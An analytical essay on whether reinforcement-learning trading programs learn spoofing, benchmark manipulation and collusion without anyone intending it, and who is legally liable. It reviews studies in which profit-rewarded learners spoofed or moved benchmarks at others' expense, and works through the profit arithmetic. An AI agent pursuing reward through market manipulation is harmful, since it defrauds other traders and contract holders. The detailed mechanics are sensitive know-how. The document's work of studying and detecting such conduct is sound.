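# Whether trading algorithms that learn for themselves arrive at unlawful-looking trades that nobody intended, and who is liable

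## Unlawful trades, intent, and how a trading program learns

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial assets by computer programs. In its older form, a person writes the trading rules and the program follows them exactly. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, contrast this with a newer form that uses reinforcement learning, in which nobody writes the rules. The program tries out trades, receives a score for each, usually based on profit, and shifts towards the trades that scored well. The economists see signs that the practice is spreading, including an order type based on reinforcement learning that Nasdaq developed and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved. They caution that programs now in use may not rely only on the simple variant they study.

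Suppose that an investment fund owns a contract whose payout depends on the closing price of a certain share. The fund also runs a learning program that trades the share, and the program's designer scores it only on the fund's total profit. After thousands of simulated days, the program learns to buy the share heavily shortly before the close. The fund loses a little money on these purchases, but they push up the closing price, and the contract then pays out far more than the fund lost. A trader who did this on purpose would very likely have committed an offence. But the designer never asked for it and may not have noticed it, and it is not obvious what it would mean for the program to have a purpose. Whether learning programs really arrive at trades like this, and whether anybody is liable if they do, depends on how markets match orders, what separates a forbidden trade from an ordinary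 one, and how the learning works.

### The order book

Many exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled orders for an asset, ranked by price. A trader who is willing to wait enters a limit order, which is an order to buy or sell at a stated price or better. It stays in the book until somebody trades against it or the trader cancels it. A small book for one share might look like this:

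| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.97 | 300 |

If the best offer to sell a stock is $10.01 and the best bid is $9.99, the spread is two cents. If only 200 shares are offered at $10.01, a trader who wants 400 immediately has to buy the other 200 at $10.02, for an average of $10.015. The cheapest remaining offer is then $10.02, so the purchase has raised the price. Any buy order large enough to use up the best offer raises the price, whatever the buyer intended, and this is a good part of why manipulation is hard to tell from ordinary trading.

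Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker who buys 200 shares at $9.99 and sells them at $10.01 makes $4. But market makers can lose money to a customer who knows more than they do. If a customer buys at $10.01 because good news is about to lift the price to $10.10, the market maker has sold each share for nine cents too little. So market makers cancel and replace their orders all day as news arrives and their own holdings change.

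All participants can see the standing prices in an order book. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, contrasts this with a blind auction, where traders bid without seeing the other bids and offers. Traders read the book for hints about where the price will go. In the small book above, buyers want 900 shares and sellers offer 1,000, which gives little hint either way. If buyers wanted 5,900, many traders would expect the price to rise.

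### Forbidden trades and their lawful doubles

Spoofing exploits those hints. Suppose the 300 shares on offer at $10.02 belong to a trader who wants to sell them. She enters orders to buy 5,000 shares at $9.98. Other traders believe the demand is real and buy everything offered up to $10.02, including her shares. She then cancels her buy orders. If she had sold immediately, she would have received $9.99 a share at best. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, describe such orders as spurious ones that mislead traders who observe the book. Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, quote a definition from the European markets regulator ESMA that also gives the typical sequence. The trader builds up orders on one side of the book, often some way from the best price, trades on the other side, and then cancels the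 orders on the first side.

Cancelling an order does little by itself to prove spoofing, since most bids and offers are probably cancelled. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices (with Mocek Comment)* criticized the regulator's definition as too broad for this reason. According to the CFTC (2013), a spoofer must intend, when entering the order, to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. Negligence or recklessness is not enough. Cancelling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade, such as withdrawing the rest of a partly filled order, is not spoofing. However, the regulator refused to require proof that the trader also meant to manipulate the market.

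The complaint about breadth therefore seems only half right. A market maker may well expect to cancel nine orders in ten, but expecting to cancel an order if prices move is different from having decided to cancel it whatever happens. However, a record of orders does not show which of these the trader had in mind. The CFTC proposes to judge from the market context and the person's pattern of trading, though it holds that even a single order can be a violation.

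In a wash trade, the buyer and the seller are the same party. A firm that sells 1,000 shares from one of its accounts to another ten times in an afternoon adds 10,000 shares to the published volume without changing its holdings, and outsiders may conclude that the share is in demand. Large firms also do this by accident, when one of their programs buys shares that have been rising, another sells shares that look expensive, and their orders eventually match. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, calls these accidents self-trades in *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014). The notice treats them as generally genuine when they come from unrelated algorithms, and reserves the term "wash sale" for trading that somebody intends as a false show of activity.

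FINRA is stricter about repeated self-trading by a single algorithm or by several related ones. Firms must have procedures to review such trading and to prevent a pattern of it, even an unintended one. Algorithms within the same smallest unit of a firm's internal controls count as related unless the firm can show otherwise, for example by pointing to different supervisors or to barriers against sharing information. This is a duty to supervise, and an unintended self-trade is still not a wash sale.

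The program in the opening example manipulated a benchmark, a published reference price on which other contracts pay out. Futures traders call this "banging the close". Better Regulation's *Banging the Close* (2011) defines it as buying or selling a large number of futures contracts while the exchange is determining the settlement price, to benefit an even larger position that pays out on that price. To see why it is profitable, suppose that in the small order book the last trade of the day sets the closing price, the previous trade was at $10.00, and the fund's contract covers 50,000 shares. Buying 400 shares at an average of $10.015 costs the fund $6 more than buying them at $10.00. The last trade is now at $10.02, so the contract is worth $1,000 more.

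Many honest traders also buy heavily near a price fixing. An index fund that has to own the share by the evening may move the closing price just as far. The CFTC accepts that a large effect on a settlement price violates its rule on closing periods only if the trader also showed an intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading. Intent to affect the price is not always enough either. Skadden's *Correcting CFTC Course on Manipulative Intent* (2019) recounts a case in which a court refused to treat that intent as enough, because doing so would have stopped anyone with an open position from ever bidding again. A bank's hedging also moves prices, and a court quoted in Katten's *Second Circuit Opinion Allows Market Manipulation Claims Based on Hedging Activity* agreed that this is not manipulative by itself.

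Collusion requires at least two parties. If two market makers agree by telephone to quote $9.97 and $10.03 instead of $9.99 and $10.01, the spread their customers pay rises from two cents to six, and the firms have probably broken competition law. Suppose instead that each firm, without communicating with the other, widens its quotes because it is worried about better-informed customers. The order book looks the same, but there is no agreement. The wider spread only makes up for larger losses to those customers, so neither firm earns more than competition would allow.

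Tacit collusion lies between these cases because the rivals earn more than competition would allow but have not agreed to anything. Dou and colleagues define a collusive outcome by what traders do and earn, and note that legal definitions usually stress intent instead. Under their definition, the traders must together earn more than they would if each traded in its own best interest, given what the others do. Each must also be able to make a short-term gain at the others' expense by trading differently. The definition does not specify why the traders hold back. They may fear retaliation, or they may just have a poor opinion of aggressive trading. Two programs can meet both conditions without ever exchanging a message.

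### Scienter

American lawyers call the guilty state of mind scienter. In *ATSI Commns v. Shaar Fund* (2007), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described it as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, or else reckless conduct. Under the definition the CFTC uses, conduct is reckless if it falls so far short of ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. The court added that in some cases "scienter is the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation", and later courts have repeated the remark. The Second Circuit (2022) did so in the case of a trading firm that, on the evidence the SEC (2019) put before a jury, had placed and cancelled orders to trick others and had traded shares to shift the prices of options. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) quotes a similar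 observation by the economists Kyle and Viswanathan, that a legal and an illegal scheme may consist of identical behaviour and differ only in what the trader privately knows.

It is hard to identify manipulation from the price alone, without considering the trader's intent. The CFTC glossary defines an artificial price as one that a manipulation has pushed away from the level set by supply and demand, so calling a price artificial requires already knowing that there was a manipulation. Courts often ask whether a trade sent a false signal about the asset's value, but whether a burst of genuine buying at the close is a false signal depends at least partly on why the buyer bought. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) criticizes this reliance on intent. It objects that US regulators treat genuine open-market trades as manipulative if the trader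 had manipulative intent, but never explain how those trades harm the market. The objection is awkward for learning programs, because any harm a distorted closing price does to people whose contracts depend on it is the same when nobody meant to distort it.

Courts cannot observe a trader's intent directly, so they infer it from evidence. The Second Circuit accepts facts that show both motive and opportunity, or strong circumstantial evidence of conscious misbehaviour or recklessness, provided that the guilty explanation is at least as compelling as any innocent one. This works reasonably well for people, because someone who makes the same odd, profitable trades every afternoon generally knows what he is doing, as does someone who writes a program to make them. The inference is much weaker when the program learned to make those trades in training.

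### How a program learns from reward

To set up reinforcement learning, a designer needs a list of situations, a list of actions and a reward. For the fund's program, a situation might be the time left before the close and the current price of the share. The actions might be to do nothing, buy 400 shares or sell 400 shares. The reward is the change in the fund's wealth after each action. The program stores a table with one number for every pair of situation and action. Each number is a running estimate of how much profit, immediate and later, will follow from taking that action in that situation. With six situations and three actions, the table has eighteen numbers, which are arbitrary at the start.

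Training then repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The program observes the situation, picks an action, receives the reward, reaches a new situation, and updates only the number for the original situation and the action it took there.

Usually the program picks the action with the highest number, which researchers call exploitation. Occasionally it picks at random from the whole list, which they call exploration. Without exploration, it could get stuck on the first profitable action it tried. Dou and colleagues let the probability of a random choice shrink towards zero as training goes on, so their programs try many actions at first and end up repeating what worked. Exploration can also lead a program to a manipulative trade that no one suggested. The trade, or the steps that make it up, need only be possible with the actions on the list, and the random choices have to hit on it in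 a situation where it is profitable.

The correction itself follows a formula. In Q-learning, the variant that Dou and colleagues use, it is:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest experience gets relative to all earlier experience. The discount factor ρ, also between 0 and 1, makes later profit count for a little less than profit now. The "best estimate in the next situation" is the highest number in the table for the situation the program is now in.

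Take the fund's program shortly before the close, with the share at $10.00. From earlier rounds the table holds an estimate of 60 for doing nothing and 50 for buying 400 shares, so left to exploitation the program would do nothing. This time a random choice makes it buy. The immediate reward is −6, the extra cost of the 400 shares. The next situation is the close itself with the share at $10.02, where the best action is to wait for the contract to pay, and the table already holds an estimate of 1,000 for that. With α at 0.1 and ρ at 0.99, the update is:

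new estimate = 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−6 + 0.99 × 1,000) = 45 + 98.4 = 143.4

Buying now ranks above doing nothing, so the program will buy the next time it meets this situation, without relying on luck. If each later attempt goes the same way, the estimate climbs towards 984. The purchase lost money at the time, but the last term of the formula credited it with the contract's later gain. This is how a program can learn to accept a loss on one trade for a larger gain on another without any rule about closing prices.

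Dou and colleagues call α the forgetting rate, because each update shrinks the weight of older experiences. When α is 0.1, an experience twenty updates old still has a weight of about 1.2 per cent, but at 0.5 it has practically none. In a noisy market, a program with a high α bases its estimate of an action on a handful of recent results, so it may abandon a good action after a run of bad luck. Since the formula corrects estimates only for actions the program tries, a wrong estimate for an abandoned action can stay wrong indefinitely.

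A neural network replaces the table with a function that has many adjustable weights, so the program can take in far more detail, such as the whole order book, and produce estimates for new situations. But nobody can simply look up what the program has learned, as they could with a table.

### Three meanings of "without intent"

Saying that a program manipulated a market without intent may mean that the designer did not aim for the trade, that the designer did not foresee it, or that the program itself has no representation of misleading anyone. Each claim needs different evidence, and a study can establish the first without settling the other two.

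You can mostly tell whether the designer aimed at an unlawful-looking trade by reading the reward function and the training set-up. If the formula rewards only profit, and the designer has not supplied manipulative trades to copy, the designer was not aiming at that trade. For example, *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) reports that a learner that maximised only profit arrived at spoofing by itself.

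Foresight is a separate question from intent. Byrd had built a program that recognises spoofing before training the learner, so the result was probably not a complete surprise. Researchers who study manipulation tend to build markets in which it could be profitable, and then look for it. Their results therefore don't show whether a designer at a trading firm, with other things to worry about, would have foreseen it. But they do make later claims of surprise less believable. This matters because scienter can include recklessness, so a designer who knew of the danger and trained the program on profit alone is in a worse position than one who had no reason to suspect it.

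*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) assumes, but does not measure, that learning agents pursue reward without explicit economic understanding or awareness of regulation. The assumption is plainly correct for the fund's program with its eighteen numbers. Its situations consist of a time and a price, its actions are three orders, and no entry in its table represents another trader, let alone what another trader believes. It is harder to tell whether the assumption holds for a large neural network, because the network's profits and orders would look the same whether or not something inside it tracked how other traders react. A researcher would have to examine the network itself to find out.

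Spoofing is a difficult case even for the simple program, because the CFTC requires an intent to cancel but not an intent to manipulate. The program's table can easily contain a high estimate for entering a large order and, in the situation that follows, a high estimate for cancelling it. Neither estimate has anything to do with deception, but it is much less clear whether the two amount to an intent to cancel.

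## One learner that moved a price benchmark

Researchers at the University of Michigan built a simulated market to study benchmark manipulation, the kind of trade the fund's program made in the opening example. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) tests whether a profit-maximizing trader would choose a manipulative strategy that the researchers wrote by hand. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) adds a program that develops its own strategy by reinforcement learning.

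The work responds to the scandal over LIBOR, an estimate of the interest rate at which banks could borrow from each other. The banks that supplied the figures had money at stake in the result. Afterwards many regulators and academics wanted benchmarks calculated from actual trades instead. This rules out manipulation by misreporting, but a trader can still move the benchmark by trading. Shearer and colleagues point to alleged cases of this involving exchange rates in 2014 and a stock-market volatility index in 2018.

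### The simulated market

The market has one security, an order book, ten background traders and one potential manipulator. Every order is for one unit. A run lasts 10,000 time steps, and each trader arrives at random, about 50 times on average. On arrival, the trader cancels any unfilled order, receives a new, imprecise signal of the security's value, and places a new order that is equally likely to be a buy or a sell.

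The security's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader also has private reasons to want more or fewer units, which the researchers represent by adding random amounts to that trader's valuation. Because their valuations differ, traders can gain by trading with each other. If a trader who values a unit at 101,000 buys it from one who values it at 99,000, their combined gain, which economists call surplus, is 2,000 whatever price they agree on.

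The background traders use a strategy called zero-intelligence. Despite the name, they combine their signals into a sensible estimate of value, but they set prices crudely. Each trader picks a random profit between 0 and 1,000 and sets her price to earn it. If she values the unit at 100,000 and picks 400, she bids 99,600. She also has a threshold for accepting less. With a threshold of 0.8, she takes any standing offer that gives her at least 80 per cent of that profit, or 320.

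The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the run, which is the total value of the trades divided by the total quantity traded. Shearer and colleagues chose this formula because Duffie and Dworczak's theoretical paper *Robust Benchmark Design* (2014) had found it fairly hard to distort. Many real benchmarks use more complicated calculations, which could be easier or harder to move.

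Unlike the background traders, the manipulator has a stake in the benchmark, because it has outside holdings of either plus 40 or minus 40 units whose value depends on the benchmark. Its total result is its trading surplus plus its holdings multiplied by the benchmark. It therefore gains 40 for each point the benchmark rises if its holdings are plus 40, or for each point the benchmark falls if they are minus 40.

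### A manipulator written by hand

The hand-written manipulator sets a price as a background trader would, then shifts it by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its holdings. Suppose it values a unit at 100,000 and would ordinarily bid 99,600. Adding 2,500 raises its bid to 102,100. Because this bid exceeds its valuation, it takes the best standing offer between 100,000 and 102,100. If that offer is 100,800, it pays 800 more than its valuation, and a high price enters the average.

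Whether this is profitable depends on the other traders, who might trade differently when a manipulator is in the market. Shearer and colleagues therefore looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no trader could do better by switching alone. Background traders could choose among five thresholds between 0.1 and 1, and the manipulator could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Because chance strongly affects any single run, the researchers simulated at least 50,000 runs for each combination they assessed. They also approximated the game with ten background traders by a smaller game with three, to keep the number of combinations manageable.

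They repeated this for both directions of manipulation in three environments, which differed in how much the underlying value jumped and how accurately traders could observe it. In all six settings they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500, or 2.5 per cent of the security's average value. The manipulator could have traded honestly, with a shift of zero, or chosen the largest shift available, but neither would have earned it more.

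### When overpaying is profitable

The reason can be seen in a simpler example. Suppose that 1,000 shares change hands in the period that counts towards a benchmark. Other traders exchange 900 of them at $100, and a learner buys the other 100 at $101. The average is then:

(900 × 100 + 100 × 101) / 1,000 = 100.10

If the shares are still worth $100 each afterwards, the learner has overpaid by $100 in total, but it has also raised the benchmark by $0.10. If its outside contracts pay out on 5,000 units of the benchmark, the contracts gain $500, and the learner is $400 ahead.

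More generally, let the learner buy q shares at d dollars above the going price, when the total volume is V and its exposure to the benchmark is E units. It overpays by q × d. This raises the average by q × d / V, so its contracts gain E × q × d / V. Subtracting the cost gives:

net profit = q × d × (E / V − 1)

If nobody else's prices change, the trade therefore pays whenever the exposure is larger than the total volume. The number of shares and the size of the overpayment determine how much the learner makes or loses, but not which of the two it does. For the same purchase of 100 shares at $101:

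| Exposure (units) | Gain on contracts | Overpayment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50 | $100 | −$50 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 1,500 | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| 5,000 | $500 | $100 | $400 |

The learner cannot keep raising its profit by buying more, because its own purchases add to the total volume. If the others still exchange 900 shares and the learner can buy any number at $101, its profit peaks at about $1,657, when it buys about 1,221 shares. If it buys 4,100 shares, the total volume reaches 5,000, equal to the learner's exposure, and its profit falls to zero.

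A benchmark that averages many trades is much harder to exploit than a price set by one trade. In the opening example, the fund spent an extra $6 on 400 shares and gained $1,000, because the last trade alone determined the closing price. If its contract for 50,000 shares had paid out on the day's average price instead, and 100,000 shares had traded that day, the same purchase would have gained the fund only $3.

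But exposures larger than the volume are possible in real markets. Zhang (2019) observes that the contracts settled on a benchmark often far exceed the trades used to calculate it. The rule depends on one trader's net exposure, after subtracting contracts that cancel out, rather than the whole market's. Still, if the outstanding contracts cover twenty times the relevant volume, a trader whose net exposure is more than a twentieth of them exceeds the threshold.

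Assuming that other people's prices stay the same can also make the benchmark look harder to move than it is. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the next buyers may have to pay more too. Suppose that in the example this raises the price of 300 of the others' shares from $100 to $100.50. The average rises by a further $0.15, to $100.25, and the learner breaks even with an exposure of only 400 units. The rule is therefore a rough guide to when a benchmark is in danger, and exposures below its threshold may still be harmful.

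This probably matters for the Michigan market too. Eleven traders who each arrive about 50 times enter about 550 single-unit orders, enough for at most 275 trades. The actual number must be lower, since traders withdraw unfilled orders. These settings alone do not determine whether holdings of 40 units exceeded the volume, but the holdings did not strictly have to exceed it, because the manipulator's orders could affect the prices of other trades.

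### Who gained and who lost

Shearer and colleagues found that the manipulator did worse in the market itself when it manipulated, as one would expect of a trader who buys too high or sells too low, but its gain on the outside holdings more than made up for this. The background traders as a group also gained, because the manipulator gave them better prices.

The combined surplus of everyone trading went up because this total includes the manipulator's gain on its contracts but leaves out the losses of the people on the other side of them. In the worked example, the sellers gain $100, the learner gains $400 and the holders of the opposite contracts lose $500. Manipulation only moved money around, and those who lost it may not have traded the share at all.

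The manipulation also reduced the total surplus from trading, not counting gains and losses on the contracts. Take the manipulator that pays 100,800 for a unit it values at 100,000, and suppose the seller valued the unit at 100,500. The seller gains 300 and the manipulator loses 800, so together they are 500 worse off because the unit went to someone who valued it less. Shearer and colleagues add that a distorted benchmark is less useful for managing risk and can cause loans to be mispriced, though their simulation does not measure these effects.

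The traders best placed to notice the manipulation profit from it, which complicates enforcement. As a group, the ten background traders have no reason to avoid the manipulator or to complain. In the worked example, with an exposure of 1,500 units, they would gain $100 and the manipulator $50.

### From a written strategy to a learned one

The hand-written manipulator shifts its prices by the same amount regardless of market conditions. Shearer and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested developing a manipulator that responds to those conditions, which a learning program can do.

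The Michigan group trained its learner by deep deterministic policy gradient, a method suited to decisions on a continuous scale, such as what price to bid. A Q-learning table would need a separate entry for every possible price, so this method uses two neural networks instead. One network outputs an action for each situation. The other estimates the profit that will follow from that action, and training corrects its estimates much as the Q-learning formula corrects a table. Training also adjusts the action network in small steps towards actions with higher estimated profit. The method explores by adding random noise to the actions.

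The reward was trading profit plus the change in the value of the outside holdings. In the worked example, buying 100 shares at $101 would lose $100 on the trade but add $500 to the value of the outside holdings. The reward would be 400, and the program would become more likely to make the same trade again.

The learner arrived at manipulative strategies. Shearer and Rauterberg report the same pattern of gains and losses as in the earlier study, with outsiders bearing the losses.

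### Whether the manipulation arose without design

Michigan News Source reported that Wellman had warned the US Senate in 2023 that AI might learn to manipulate markets without explicit instruction. That fairly describes the experiment, since nobody told the learner to overpay and nothing in its reward referred to manipulation. The stronger claim that the manipulation arose without design is harder to accept. The learner found the strategy only because its reward included the outside holdings. If the designer had left them out, the purchase at $101 would have scored −100, and every similar purchase would have scored a loss in proportion to the overpayment. Training would then have steered the program away from the trade.

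The holdings can change what a program of this kind learns only through its trades' effect on the benchmark. Their size is fixed, and the program cannot buy or sell them, so if its trades had no effect on the benchmark, the holdings would add the same amount to its score on average whatever it did. A designer who had thought about this for a few minutes would have seen what the program was likely to learn.

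The danger was also well known. Duffie and Dworczak had pointed out years earlier that traders whose profits depend on a benchmark may have an incentive to manipulate it. Before the first Michigan study appeared, American and British regulators had fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating exchange rates, according to Shearer and colleagues. A firm that trains a program on the same incentive has little reason to be surprised when the program responds to it. The firm could also have compared its exposure with the usual trading volume before it started.

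Shearer and colleagues at Michigan, who have also proposed changes to the law, regard the reward as an ordinary commercial objective. They describe their manipulator simply as an investor who tries to maximise combined profits from the market and the benchmark. Most firms care about their total profit, and a designer may well make it the reward without thinking about where each part comes from.

A bank also has good reasons to include outside contracts in a program's score. Suppose a bank has sold a contract on which it loses $1,000 for every dollar that a share rises, and it buys 1,000 shares to protect itself. A program scored only on the shares would treat this protection as a risky bet. If the bank wants the program to limit risk, the score has to include both the shares and the contract. The trades alone would not settle what the program is doing either, because hedging or index funds'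 purchases could also explain them. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* adds another innocent explanation, a broker's duty to get clients a good price.

These arguments are mostly compatible. An honest designer might write this reward for commercial reasons, so the reward alone is weak evidence that the designer was aiming at manipulation. But the designer may well have been able to foresee the result. Many firms share this objective, and it has tempted human traders before, so people have had plenty of opportunity to learn its effects. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a firm can get benchmark manipulation without asking for it, but it does little to excuse a firm for not expecting it.

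Leaving the holdings out of the reward would be a simple precaution where the program doesn't need to hedge them, but it may not be enough. If a firm trains fifty programs on trading profit alone and keeps the one that coincided with the highest firm-wide profit, it may still select a program that happens to push the benchmark in the direction that benefits the holdings. The holdings would then influence the choice of program even though they were never part of the reward.

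Some kinds of price manipulation don't require outside holdings. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* used the same training method for a program that earned money only from buying and selling one asset. The program learned to make round trips, in which a trader buys and later sells the same quantity, that profited from its own effect on the price. These profits are possible in a market where large trades move the price less per share than small ones do.

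Suppose buying one share raises the price by $1, but selling four at once lowers it by only $2, and each order trades halfway between the prices before and after it. Starting from $100, a trader who buys four shares one at a time pays $100.50, $101.50, $102.50 and $103.50, or $408. The price is now $104. Selling all four together brings in $103 each, or $412, for a profit of $4. If the sale had lowered the price by $4 instead, the trader would have received $408 and made nothing.

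The program found such strategies using only the time, its remaining inventory and the current price as altered by its own trades. It had no model of how trades affect prices. A designer who rewarded a program only for earning money from trading could more plausibly claim to be surprised by this than one who put benchmark contracts into the reward, because the objective itself is innocent. However, the researchers had chosen a market in which profitable round trips existed, and had confirmed this mathematically before they tested the program. A trading firm does not choose how its market responds to large orders, and may not know how it will respond.

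### One learner among traders that do not learn

The Michigan market contains one learner, and nobody in it loses money when the benchmark rises. In a real market, traders in that position would have a reason to push the benchmark down. Two equally skilled programs with opposite holdings might largely cancel out each other's effect on the benchmark, while both lost money on their trades. The experiment therefore shows what a learner can do when no other participant has a stake in the benchmark.

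The background traders do not learn either. In the hand-written stage they could choose the threshold that suited them best, but they do not adapt during a run when one participant keeps paying too much. This may matter less in ordinary trading than it seems to. Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to search for strategies that would beat well-tuned zero-intelligence traders, and the learned strategies earned only modestly more. But a predictable manipulator would give the other traders much more to learn. They could hold out for higher prices whenever it needed to buy. This might not stop the manipulation, because the higher prices would also go into the benchmark.

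## Learners that place and cancel orders as a spoofer does

The Michigan learner moved its benchmark by trading, whereas a spoofer influences prices with orders that she hopes nobody will trade against. Spoofing therefore takes more steps than overpaying for shares. A program has to enter an order that earns nothing, profit from a different trade while others react to that order, and then cancel it. Several researchers have reported programs that do this, but some of those researchers supplied the manipulative strategy themselves.

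### Built and emergent manipulators

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models an investor who moves across a small grid. Each square is a level of portfolio growth, and one square is blocked because too few people are willing to trade. The investor can make honest trades or manipulative ones, which move the obstacle out of the way. From one starting square, a manipulator reaches the target in two moves and an honest investor needs four. The program worked out when to manipulate, but the researchers had already defined manipulation and decided that it would work. They say they chose this grid partly because manipulation might not have been optimal on a more complex one.

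Models like this are useful for studying how a manipulator responds to incentives. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, only honest actions remained optimal. Making manipulation shift the obstacle only one time in ten did not eliminate it. In Cartea (2020), a mathematical model of an investor who uses spoof orders to sell at a better price, the investor also spoofs less as the expected fine rises.

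The label "manipulator" may be a poor guide to what a trading program can do. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) train a "manipulator" on hourly cryptocurrency prices, rewarding it for every change in its position. This encourages rapid trading in and out, but the program's trades cannot affect prices in the model, so it cannot manipulate the market.

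To find out whether a program will manipulate a market without being trained to, researchers have to reward it for profit alone and observe what it does. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes that spoofing by trading agents, "inadvertent or otherwise, arises often", but it pools studies that did this with studies that did not. One of the latter trained a program specifically to disguise spoofing as market making. That study shows that a program can learn to hide spoofing, but it is no evidence that a program would start spoofing by itself.

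### A learner scored on profit

Byrd ran the fullest experiment that rewarded the learner only for profit. The simulated market has 1,010 background traders. Five hundred submit orders at random prices around their own valuation of the share, and another 500 buy when the price is below their valuation and sell when it is above. The other ten are fast traders who predict short-term price movements from the order book. A displayed order can directly mislead only these ten.

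Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It buys shares, places large bids slightly below the best bid, and waits for other traders to raise the price. It moves its bids to keep up with the market without letting anyone trade against them, then sells its shares and cancels the bids. Byrd simulated 1,160 trading days with different versions of this program and recorded every order and cancellation in the market.

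Byrd used these records to train a recogniser, a neural network that estimates whether a sequence of twenty actions is spoofing. Of about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2 per cent came from the spoofer. The recogniser's output, called its activation, runs from 0 to 1. On roughly half a million sequences kept out of training, the recogniser missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 others.

Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with Q-learning traders. A restricted trader could only buy at the going price, sell what it held, or do nothing. An unrestricted trader could also place, cancel or replace bids slightly below the market. The reward for both was the dollar gain or loss on closing a position, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. Byrd trained each trader for ten simulated days, measured its results over another ten, and repeated this ten times. Two more traders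 had the same actions as the unrestricted trader but received guidance from the recogniser.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rules, written by hand | $517 | 0.000 |
| Spoofing rules, written by hand | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learner with guided choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |
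| Learner with guided reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |

The unrestricted learner's profit in the table is for bids of 2,500 shares, while its activation is an average over all the bid sizes that Byrd tried. Profit depended heavily on bid size, at $23,644 for 750 shares and a peak of $120,997 for 1,500. The learner also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects came from days when somebody traded against its bids.

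Other traders lost far more than the learner gained. The gains and losses in Byrd's profit figures balance if the figures are averages per trader. On that reading, the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day when the unrestricted learner used bids of 2,500 shares, and the learner gained less than 1 per cent of that. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who never look at the order book, presumably because the misled traders were buying from them at inflated prices. With the restricted learner in the market, the ten fast traders together lost about $14,000 a day.

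### What the recogniser recognises

Byrd states that "spoofing" in this experiment means a high activation of the recogniser. The final version of the recogniser uses only whether each action places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or to sell, ignoring price and size. Its training labels depended only on which trader had produced the sequence. A high activation therefore means that a trader's sequence of actions resembles the hand-written spoofer's. It does not establish an intent to cancel, on which the legal test depends.

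An honest market maker who cancels often might produce similar sequences. Byrd lists no market makers among the background traders, so the recogniser's excellent test results are probably a poor guide to how often it would flag one.

Still, there is evidence besides the activation. The unrestricted learner earned about as much as the hand-written spoofing rules and over a hundred times as much as the honest rules. The losses fell on the traders who read the order book, as one would expect from spoofing. I find it hard to explain all of this by patient, honest bidding.

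The result is less surprising given how much help the learner had. None of its actions is manipulative by itself, but Byrd had already written a profitable spoofing strategy using the same list of situations and actions, to check that one existed. The learner also had only six possible actions at each step. The experiment shows that a profit reward can be enough to produce spoofing when a spoofing strategy is this easy to find. A trading firm's program might have a much longer list of actions, and the experiment gives little idea of how often such a program would end up spoofing.

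*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a 2024 follow-up by Warlick, supervised by Byrd, suggests that such learners do not always turn to spoofing. Warlick used the same simulator but replaced the Q-learning table with a neural network. The network also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel orders, but it often learned to profit without spoofing, perhaps because it could pick up market patterns that the simpler learner could not.

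### Training a learner not to spoof

Byrd used the recogniser to guide learners in two ways. One changes the reward. When the learner closes a profitable position, the program multiplies the profit by one minus the activation:

guided reward = profit × (1 − activation)

If the learner makes $1,000 and the activation is 0.9, the profit counts as only $100. In the other method, before each choice, the program adds each possible action in turn to the learner's recent history and runs the recogniser on the result. It then scales down that action's estimated value in the same way, so the learner becomes less likely to choose a profitable action that would complete a spoofing pattern.

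Both guided learners earned about a third as much as the unrestricted one, with less than a tenth of the activation. They also avoided its very large losses. Byrd concludes that they remained profitable without learning to spoof.

I am less sure of this. A guided learner earned about forty times as much as the honest hand-written rules, and that money must have come from other traders. By the same arithmetic as before, the ten fast traders lost about $768,000 a day when the guided learner was in the market, roughly a ninth of what they lost with the unrestricted learner but about 55 times what they lost with the restricted one. Some of the difference may come from honest trading, since the guided learner could place patient bids and the restricted learner could not. But milder spoofing, or spoofing that the recogniser misses, would also produce these figures.

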